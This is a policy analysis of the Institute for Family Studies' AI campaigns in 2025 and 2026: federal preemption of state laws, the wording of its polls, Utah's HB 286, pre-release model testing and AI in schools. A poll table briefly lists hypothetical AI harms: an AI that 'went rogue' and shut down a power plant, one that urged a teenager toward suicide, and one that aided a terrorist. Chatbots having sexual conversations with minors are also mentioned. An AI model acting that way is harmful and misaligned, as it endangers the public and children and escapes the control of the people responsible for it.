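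Others had more direct power over the outcome. Forty state attorneys general from both parties opposed the measure, as did 260 state lawmakers, half of them Republicans, according to Common Dreams. Blackburn, Josh Hawley and Rand Paul asked the Senate majority leader to drop it. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene said she would vote against the whole bill if it returned to the House with the moratorium, a serious threat because the House had passed the bill so narrowly. These politicians had their own reasons. Blackburn was worried about musicians, Hawley about jobs, and Senator Ron Johnson about states' right to experiment.

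Toscano told Bullivant that IFS was "a small part" of a mass movement. He called Blackburn and Hawley the foundation of the 99 votes and described bill analyses by three Heritage researchers, including Daniel Cochrane, as critical. American Affairs' *Beyond Safetyism* (2025) likewise credits a backlash from social conservatives and defenders of states' rights without singling out one group. IFS helped show that the opposition was bipartisan, but there is no sign that it changed a decisive vote.

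### The case for preemption

David Sacks, the venture capitalist who was then Trump's adviser on AI, championed preemption inside the White House. Its supporters mainly cited competition with China and conflicting state rules.

Vice President JD Vance made the first argument, about competition with China, in May 2025, when he warned that if America paused and China did not, Americans could end up "enslaved to PRC-mediated AI," The Dispatch reported. On this view, even sensible rules are dangerous if they cause delay. The second argument is about the cost of compliance. Adam Thierer, a technology policy analyst, told Congress that state bills contained many different definitions, compliance requirements and liability threats, which would hurt small developers most. A startup may not be able to pay lawyers to track the laws of 50 states, as a large company can.

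Conservatives also distrusted state laws because they feared progressive influence over AI. Vance argued that preemption would stop "progressive" states from controlling AI's future, according to Schneier on Security's *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI* (2025). Conservatives often cited Colorado's law requiring companies to assess the impact of algorithms used in important decisions such as hiring. American Affairs, though it favors some AI regulation, says the prospect of states writing progressive ideas into AI "rightly alarms most conservatives."

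IFS answered the China argument in *Americans Oppose the AI Regulation Moratorium by a 3-to-1 Margin*, which maintained that lawmakers could protect American industry and American families at the same time. It listed laws that the moratorium would block, such as a Utah rule against advertising to users of mental-health chatbots and state bans on AI-generated child pornography. The examples are well chosen, since Utah's restriction on advertisements in therapy apps seems very unlikely to help China overtake the United States.

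These are also the easiest cases for IFS. They don't address Thierer's complaint about overlapping rules or show that Colorado's law is worth its cost. IFS would have found it harder to oppose a federal law that replaced the state rules with one national standard, but the moratorium set no standard. Amodei made this point in the op-ed that the Senate Commerce Committee quoted, writing that states would be unable to act, with "no national policy as a backstop." The institute's comparison with Section 230 reflects the same fear.

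### What the polls measured

IFS made public opinion central to its case, with three YouGov polls in six months:

| | June 2025 | September 2025 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample | 763 people who voted in 2024 | 2,000 adults | Voters; number not published |
| Question | Support or oppose a ten-year block on state AI regulation | Which should Congress put first: preventing state AI laws or protecting children from AI | Support or oppose a block on state AI regulation in a military spending bill |
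| Result | 55% opposed, 18% in favor, 27% unsure | 90% chose protecting children | 57% opposed, 19% in favor, 24% unsure |

The June question, about "Congressional legislation that would block states from regulating A.I. for ten years," was short and fairly neutral. "Block" has a negative connotation, but the question included neither supporters' nor opponents' reasons. Among Trump voters, 44 percent opposed the moratorium, more than 20 points above the share who supported it.

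A later IFS report gives the June sample as 1,000. Most likely YouGov interviewed 1,000 adults, 763 of whom said they had voted in 2024, and the later report used the larger number. The published percentages are based on the 763 respondents.

The claim that young voters opposed the moratorium by 7 to 1 deserves more caution. The Institute for Family Studies put opposition among voters aged 18 to 34 at 70 percent, which implies that under 10 percent supported it. If a fifth of the sample was that young, the ratio depends on about 15 people. In November the same age group opposed preemption by 61 percent to 22 percent, or less than 3 to 1.

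September's "9-to-1" result is the weakest evidence about preemption. The Institute for Family Studies' *Americans Want A.I. Safeguards By a 9-to-1 Margin* made respondents choose between stopping state laws "that could burden tech companies and slow industry growth" and protecting children from harms "such as addiction, sexual exploitation, and suicide." The first option mentioned only the industry's interests, with nothing about China or small firms, while the second raised the prospect of children's suicides. If the survey followed the order in its appendix, respondents had also just answered a question about chatbots having sexual conversations with minors.

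Respondents had to pick one option even if they wanted both, for example a federal child-safety law that replaced state ones. The answers therefore can't support the institute's conclusion that voters "clearly do not want Congress blocking states." Toscano and Hayden (2025) nevertheless told Republicans that they had a "mandate," based on questions from the same survey about suing AI companies and making them act in users' interests. In a November article in Compact, Toscano also wrongly wrote that 96 percent of Trump voters put safeguards ahead of industry. The figure was 89 percent, and the 96 percent comes from the question about banning sexual chatbots for minors.

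The Institute for Family Studies' *Poll*, the November survey, returned to a plain question, but asked about putting a provision into "a military spending bill that would block states from regulating artificial intelligence." Someone who liked preemption but disliked attaching it to a defense bill would have answered "oppose." This probably made little difference, since the result was so close to June's.

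A poll by another firm helps distinguish voters' opinions from the effects of question wording. Echelon Insights surveyed 1,022 voters for Common Sense Media in May 2025. According to Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* (2025), 59 percent opposed putting the moratorium in the budget bill. Among Republicans, 50 percent were opposed and 31 percent were in favor. Those results are close to the institute's. But when Echelon asked voters to choose between protecting young people online and avoiding regulation to promote growth, 86 percent chose protection and 7 percent chose avoiding regulation. In both firms' polls, the answers were far more lopsided when the question set children against growth.

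Common Sense Media was campaigning against the moratorium, so its poll isn't a fully independent check. Still, both polls found that a majority of voters opposed the moratorium and that Republicans opposed it by a smaller margin. Neither sponsor reported testing whether voters would still oppose it after hearing the other side's arguments. Some might not, since about a quarter of the voters in IFS's polls were unsure.

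### The second attempt

The idea of blocking state AI laws came back within weeks of the Senate vote. The July action plan told federal agencies to consider a state's "AI regulatory climate" when awarding money for AI, and to limit funding if the state's rules might make that funding less effective. It also said that the federal government should not interfere with "prudent" state laws. EPIC's *Trump’s AI Action Plan Misses the Mark* (2025) described the funding condition as a revival of the moratorium. The condition was milder than the moratorium, since it let agencies judge each award and did not forbid states from enforcing their laws.

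In November, House Majority Leader Steve Scalise showed interest in adding preemption to the National Defense Authorization Act, a defense bill. Congress passes it every year, so legislators often attach measures that would struggle to pass alone. A draft executive order that leaked at about the same time would have directed the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission to challenge state AI laws. IFS released its third poll on November 21, and five days later Representative Doris Matsui (2025), a California Democrat, objected in a letter to both the moratorium and the draft order. Congress left preemption out of the defense bill, according to Senator Mike Moore's *203 Legislators Announce Opposition to Proposed AI Regulation Moratorium Policy*.

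Trump signed the executive order anyway, on December 11, 2025. An order can't repeal state laws, so this one puts pressure on states instead. It creates a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws, directs the Commerce Department to identify the laws it considers most burdensome, and threatens to withhold some broadband funding from states with those laws. It also directs White House officials to draft a bill preempting state AI laws that conflict with the administration's policy.

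That proposed bill must leave state child-safety laws alone. This exception meets IFS's objection on the issue where it had its strongest examples and largest polling margins. None of the institute's three polls asked whether voters would accept preemption on those terms. The exception doesn't address the institute's concerns about workers or adult users of AI companions. It also applies only to the bill and not to the order's Justice Department task force, so a state that passed a law on children and chatbots could still face a federal lawsuit.

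## 2026: Utah, the conservative coalition and federal AI rules

The December 2025 executive order directed White House officials to draft a federal AI bill, so IFS had to decide what a national law should contain as well as argue that Congress shouldn't block state laws. It began that month by polling voters again, on a much larger scale.

### The January survey

In *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, Toscano and Stone (2026) reported on a survey of almost 6,200 people. IFS combined a national sample with larger samples from Florida, Kentucky, Louisiana, Tennessee, Utah and Michigan. Five of these states are Republican and one is a swing state, but IFS interviewed voters of both parties in all six.

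About 80 percent of voters wanted Congress to make AI companies legally liable for harm to children, and 62 percent thought states should be free to regulate how businesses and households use AI. IFS also described five situations and asked whether the company responsible should face "major financial fines or penalties":

| What the AI did | Share in favor of penalties |
|---|---|
| Convinced a depressed teenager to commit suicide | 70% |
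| Gave instructions to a terrorist | 70% |
| Went rogue and shut down a power plant | 69% |
| Caused a major error in a legal case | 58% |
| Gave a student incorrect study help | 43% |

These answers are better evidence than the institute's "9-to-1" result from September 2025, because respondents did not have to choose between children and industry profits. They also suggest that people distinguish serious harm from ordinary mistakes.

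Opinion on AI companions for children was less settled than IFS suggested when Toscano and Stone described "overwhelming support for blocking and restricting access." Sixty-three percent of voters opposed them, including 23 percent who would allow exceptions. Only about 40 percent were opposed without exception, the position closest to the GUARD Act's ban. Another 30 percent thought companions were all right if they didn't replace human friends.

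IFS also ran an experiment on how AI policy affects a candidate's appeal. Each respondent considered a Republican or Democratic candidate who held one of three positions: making AI companies liable for harm to children, limiting state AI regulation, or speeding up permits for power plants that serve data centers. Respondents said whether the position made the candidate more or less attractive. IFS assigned the combinations of party and position at random, so it could compare the positions without worrying that different kinds of people had seen each one.

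Support for liability helped candidates of both parties. Republican voters were roughly neutral on preemption nationally, but in the 17 states where Trump had done best, they turned against Republican candidates who supported it. They favored such candidates in the states where he had done worst, which is hard to reconcile with Toscano and Stone's claim that there are "absolutely no pro-AI positions that are winners for elected officials."

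The state results are also less precise than the size of the survey suggests. Utah contributed just over 500 people, or about 170 for each position before any division by party. Respondents also considered one issue in isolation, but a voter in a real primary might dislike a candidate's view of preemption and still care more about taxes or immigration. Toscano and Stone advise taking what people say about switching votes "with a grain of salt."

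### Utah and HB 286

IFS soon found a use for the state figures in a dispute over HB 286, a Republican bill in Utah. The bill would have required frontier AI companies, the developers of the most capable general-purpose models, to publish plans for reducing harm to children and the public. In a one-sentence memo to Republican lawmakers in the state in February 2026, the White House called the bill "unfixable" and contrary to the administration's AI agenda, according to IFS's *Utah Poll*.

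In *The White House is wrong* (2026), the Institute for Family Studies (IFS) accused the White House of breaking a promise to conservatives. IFS argued that the wording of the December order and statements by David Sacks had assured them that the administration would not use its new powers against child-safety rules. It regarded this assurance as a compromise with Trump voters who had opposed the order.

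The charge is partly right. The order's written exception covered only the federal bill that officials were to draft, and a memo to legislators is neither a lawsuit nor a cut in funding. But Sacks's assurances were broader, and HB 286 did deal with children. If the White House objected only to the bill's other requirements, it could have asked Utah to remove them, but it called the bill "unfixable" instead.

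The memo gave no reason beyond the conflict with the administration's agenda. R Street, a free-market think tank that opposes many state AI laws, makes a fuller argument in *AI Policy Contagion*. It argues that catastrophic risks such as biological weapons are best left to federal officials with security clearances, and that some states combine frontier-model rules with child-safety rules to get around Trump's order. HB 286 does combine the two, whether or not its sponsors meant to get around the order. But a company's plan for protecting children involves no classified information, so the argument about clearances applies to only half of the bill.

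Utah does not appear to have enacted HB 286. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (October 2026) names California, New York and Illinois as the states that have passed laws overseeing frontier AI.

IFS had predicted that HB 286 would be popular. In its Utah sample, 63 percent of Republicans and 68 percent of Democrats supported states' right to regulate AI, and most respondents wanted fines for serious harm. None of those questions concerned the bill, which required companies to publish plans before any harm occurred. A more relevant poll by Public Opinion Strategies, which IFS mentions only in a footnote, found 90 percent in favor of the bill itself.

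### Alliance for a Better Future

In March, a month after the Utah memo, several conservative groups launched a joint organization, Alliance for a Better Future. Its chief executive is Janet Kelly, according to *Family Policy Alliance Announces Partnership to Protect Kids* (DeRoche, 2026). Brad Littlejohn chairs the alliance's policy council, which has members from nine organizations, including IFS, Heritage, the Family Policy Alliance, the National Center on Sexual Exploitation and the American Principles Project. Littlejohn wrote the January 2025 technology statement with Toscano and others and has since moved to American Compass.

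The alliance planned to spend at least $10 million in 2026, according to *Pro-Family Tech Coalition Launches to Protect Kids from AI Threats* (2026), a Daily Signal article reposted by QOSHE. The article does not name the donors. IFS is unlikely to be a major one, since it spent less than $1.4 million in total in 2024. A budget of $10 million would be a tenth of what Leading the Future, a political committee backed by Andreessen Horowitz, has available to fight strict AI rules.

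IFS can offer research, especially polls and studies of state law. The Family Policy Alliance has a network of state councils that can take proposals to legislatures. The new organization plans to pay for advertising and has also commissioned its own polling. OnMessage Public Strategies, which conducted it, found that 77 percent of voters preferred a candidate who protects minors to one who wants no restrictions on AI. Few politicians oppose all restrictions, so the figure is not much help in choosing between actual bills.

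The members agree on protecting children and keeping state AI laws, but they emphasize different dangers. Craig DeRoche, who leads the Family Policy Alliance, says AI exposes adolescents to "gender confusion" as well as self-harm and suicide. IFS writes more about marriage and work. Business-minded conservatives would be less likely to support its proposals on trucking and automation than a rule against sexual chatbots for minors, and the alliance's launch concentrated on children.

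AI safety groups want some of the same things, such as published safety plans and testing before release. HB 286 would have served both causes. One such group, the Future of Life Institute, has also given Toscano a platform for his argument about chatbots and the family.

The overlap is limited because the two sides worry about different failures. On Toscano's view, an AI companion could do exactly what its developer intended and still damage a child's development. Better control over AI systems would not solve that problem, and banning companions for minors would not stop a model from helping someone build a weapon.

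### A federal standard that states can exceed

The White House published its framework for federal AI legislation on March 20. It called for overriding state AI regulations and for protecting children, though many child-safety advocates wanted stronger protections. IFS responded in April with a memo by Jared Hayden, *Patchwork or Consensus?* (2026), which disputed the administration's claim that states were creating a chaotic "patchwork" of rules. But Hayden called federal preemption a normal part of American law and accepted that a "properly tailored" version could be useful.

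This was softer than the institute's position in 2025, when it argued that voters did not want Congress blocking states at all. Hayden's preferred example was the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft bill, which she had not yet introduced. Its preemption clause would let states pass stronger protections for children and consumers.

The draft would also ban AI companions for minors and phase out Section 230, which fit the institute's earlier positions. In the memo, Hayden praises only the preemption clause, which would protect the state laws IFS cares about most. But the clause would also remove much of what companies hope to gain from a national law, because they would have to meet the federal minimum and keep track of every state that went further.

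### Counting state AI laws

Hayden's main evidence was a count of 276 AI-related laws that states enacted between 2023 and 2025. He found that only 33 of them, or 12 percent, specifically regulated companies that develop or deploy AI, and that these came from 12 states. Many of the others funded research, set up task forces or governed states' own use of AI.

He was right that the number of bills is a poor measure of regulation. Sacks had cited 1,200 bills introduced in 2026, but most bills fail. In 2025, states enacted 136 of 1,136, according to the tracking service MultiState. The Consumer Federation of America (2025) used a different database and also found that very few became law. Counts vary with what each tracker includes, but Goodwin's *Congress and State Lawmakers Are Racing to Keep Up With AI* (2026) cites a similar Stanford figure of 150 AI laws for 2025.

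The count of 33 is harder to defend. Hayden says deployers include individuals, businesses and government agencies, yet his memo lists 82 laws on deepfakes and 85 on AI in government, so he must have used a narrower definition for the 33. The figure of 12 states looks low even if it covers only rules for private companies, since he reports consumer-protection laws in 28 states and laws on automated decisions in areas such as hiring, housing and insurance in 14.

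The count also stopped just before states became much more active. Tech Policy Press' *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026) reports that 14 states with one-party control passed laws on companion chatbots or similar products in the first half of 2026, compared with two in 2025. Those 14 states, acting on one subject in six months, outnumber the states Hayden found regulating AI companies in three years. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) describes states increasingly ignoring the president's warning.

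Those 14 states support his other argument, that the laws reflect a consensus, because Republicans controlled eight of them and Democrats six. In *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year*, Jones (2026) reported in December that the industry's own trade association found bipartisan interest in state regulation.

States that agree about a problem can still write incompatible rules. R Street complains that each state's chatbot law has its own definitions and procedures, and that some required notices could interrupt people who use AI as a hearing or cognitive aid. StateScoop's *State chatbot laws could create regulatory patchwork, new report warns* covers a similar complaint from ITIF, which adds that the variation may distract from safeguards against documented risks to children.

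Hayden's memo gives examples of this variation. California requires chatbots to remind users periodically that they are not human, while Maine requires a disclosure only where a reasonable consumer might be misled. Texas requires age checks on sites with public tools for making sexual material, but the chatbot laws in California and New Hampshire do not require companies to verify age. Obeying one of these laws doesn't mean breaking another, since a company could adopt the strictest rule everywhere. It would still face the compliance costs that Thierer described to Congress, and one state's legislature would in effect set policy for the rest.

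Hayden treats the state laws as a starting point for Congress, and in Compact he praised the GUARD Act for improving on them. Using state experiments this way is reasonable, but it also supports eventually adopting a single national rule.

### Testing AI before release

In April 2026, news outlets reported that the White House was considering a formal government review of new AI models before their release. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, compared the review to drug approval. IFS had criticized the administration's AI policy for a year and now had a proposal it could support.

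The Institute for Family Studies commissioned a YouGov poll of 1,000 Americans on May 7. According to its *Americans Want the White House to Safety Test AI*, 82 percent of the voters polled supported the idea and 4 percent opposed it. Support was 90 percent among Trump voters and 79 percent among Kamala Harris voters.

IFS was more interested in what the government should test for. Eighty-seven percent of respondents wanted it to evaluate how AI affects children and families, nearly as many as the 88 percent who wanted national security tests. The institute argued that experts focus on security, cyberattacks and banks, and neglect the harms that concern ordinary people.

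A majority favored testing for each of the 11 listed harms, which probably means the question was too easy. IFS did not ask respondents to rank the harms or say whether they would accept a delay or higher prices in exchange for testing. It also did not say how an examiner would measure a model's effect on families before any family had used it, and its 2025 proposal for "family impact" assessments had the same problem. Testing whether a chatbot will have a sexual conversation with a user who claims to be 13 is much more practical.

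The executive order that followed in June called for a voluntary framework in which companies would give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. The order said it did not create a licensing requirement. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the result is closer to licensing in practice, because the Commerce Department used export controls that month to make Anthropic temporarily withdraw two models. Neither the voluntary access nor the export controls amount to the drug-style approval Hassett had described.

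In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft bill that would go further by preempting state AI laws for three years. A safety group objected that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Transformer reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) that by December there were three major proposals on frontier AI, including a revised bill from Trahan, and that none would override stronger state laws. One of them, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require approval before an advanced model is released.

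These bills meet the institute's main condition on preemption, and Schiff's resembles the policy in its May poll. IFS does not appear to have taken a public position on any of the three. Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) pointed out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that a bill that passes may face a veto because the administration still prefers light regulation.

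### Collective bargaining over data

In August, IFS proposed giving communities a share in governing the data behind AI, a much less familiar idea than age checks or safety tests. Cochrane (2026), in *Building a Family-first Digital Economy*, argued that people produce most of this data jointly. A family's messages, for example, involve everyone in the conversation, so no single member can sensibly decide what happens to them.

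Cochrane proposes "Data Rights Associations", which would resemble labor unions. Households, churches, civic groups and small businesses could form them to negotiate with technology companies over what data the companies collect, what they use it for and whether they pay for it. Companies would have to bargain in good faith, and a neutral arbitrator would settle the terms if talks failed. Regulators would certify the associations, which would owe their members duties of care and loyalty.

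The proposal develops the principle of data ownership in the January 2025 statement, and it addresses a weakness in individual privacy rights. A million people who refuse a company's terms together can bargain, but one person who refuses alone loses the service and has little effect on the company.

It would be difficult to run, though. If a conversation belongs to two people in different associations, someone has to decide whose terms apply. A company might also end up with hundreds of agreements, a more complicated patchwork than the states have produced. Bargaining could win a community better privacy or a share of the profits, but it would do little about an AI companion that a teenager wants to use.

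### AI in schools

The institute's most recent campaign is about AI in schools. In early September, New York City's public schools banned AI through eighth grade for the school year and blocked companion chatbots in every grade. Los Angeles banned AI in all grades two days later. The following week, *Parents Support Pausing AI in Schools By 3-to-1* (Hayden, Toscano and Burchfiel, 2026) reported that 75 percent of parents supported a pause and 25 percent opposed it.

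YouGov had surveyed 2,000 parents of school-age children in July, before either city acted. Republicans supported a pause by about 3 to 1, and support among Democrats was similarly strong. Even among parents of high schoolers, 72 percent were in favor. The percentages include no undecided parents, whereas about a quarter of voters were unsure in the institute's polls on preemption, so some of the 75 percent may have only a weak opinion. The question was about pausing "the introduction of AI into schools," which a parent could support without wanting to remove tools that teachers already use.

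IFS released more of the survey in November. *Parents Across Party Lines Want AI Banned From Classrooms* (Terry, 2026) reports that 56 percent of parents wanted schools to block students' use of AI completely, and another quarter wanted less of it. This is a stronger result for the institute than the 75 percent, because "fully block" is much clearer than "pause."

Another survey, by the National Parents Union, an advocacy group that opposes bans, seems to point the other way. It found in September that 77 percent of parents wanted public schools to teach students to use AI tools effectively (Rubin, *Most Parents Want Students to Use AI in School*). If both surveys are roughly right, at least a third of parents want schools to teach AI and also to block students from using it. A parent could consistently hold both views. For example, they might welcome a lesson on how chatbots make mistakes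 but not want a chatbot to write their child's essay. Holquist (2026) found a similar mix of expectations and worries among parents of middle and high school students in *Parents Want Schools to Teach Responsible AI*.

Advocacy groups on each side emphasize the findings that support their position. The National Parents Union's *Protect and Prepare, Not Ban and Abandon* (2026) cites as evidence against bans the finding that only 1 percent of parents want no screen time for learning. But a parent can accept laptops and still object to AI. The same group found parents split 46 to 41 percent on whether AI helps or hurts, which does not show that they want more of it in class.

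The school results also complicate Hayden's argument in April that state laws reveal what Americans want. By his count, 25 states had funded AI degree programs or AI projects in public schools since 2023, while only two had directly restricted AI in schools. Colorado required consent for facial recognition in the curriculum, and Nevada barred schools from replacing counselors, psychologists and social workers with AI. If most parents want student use of AI blocked, state laws on AI in schools have mostly not reflected their views.
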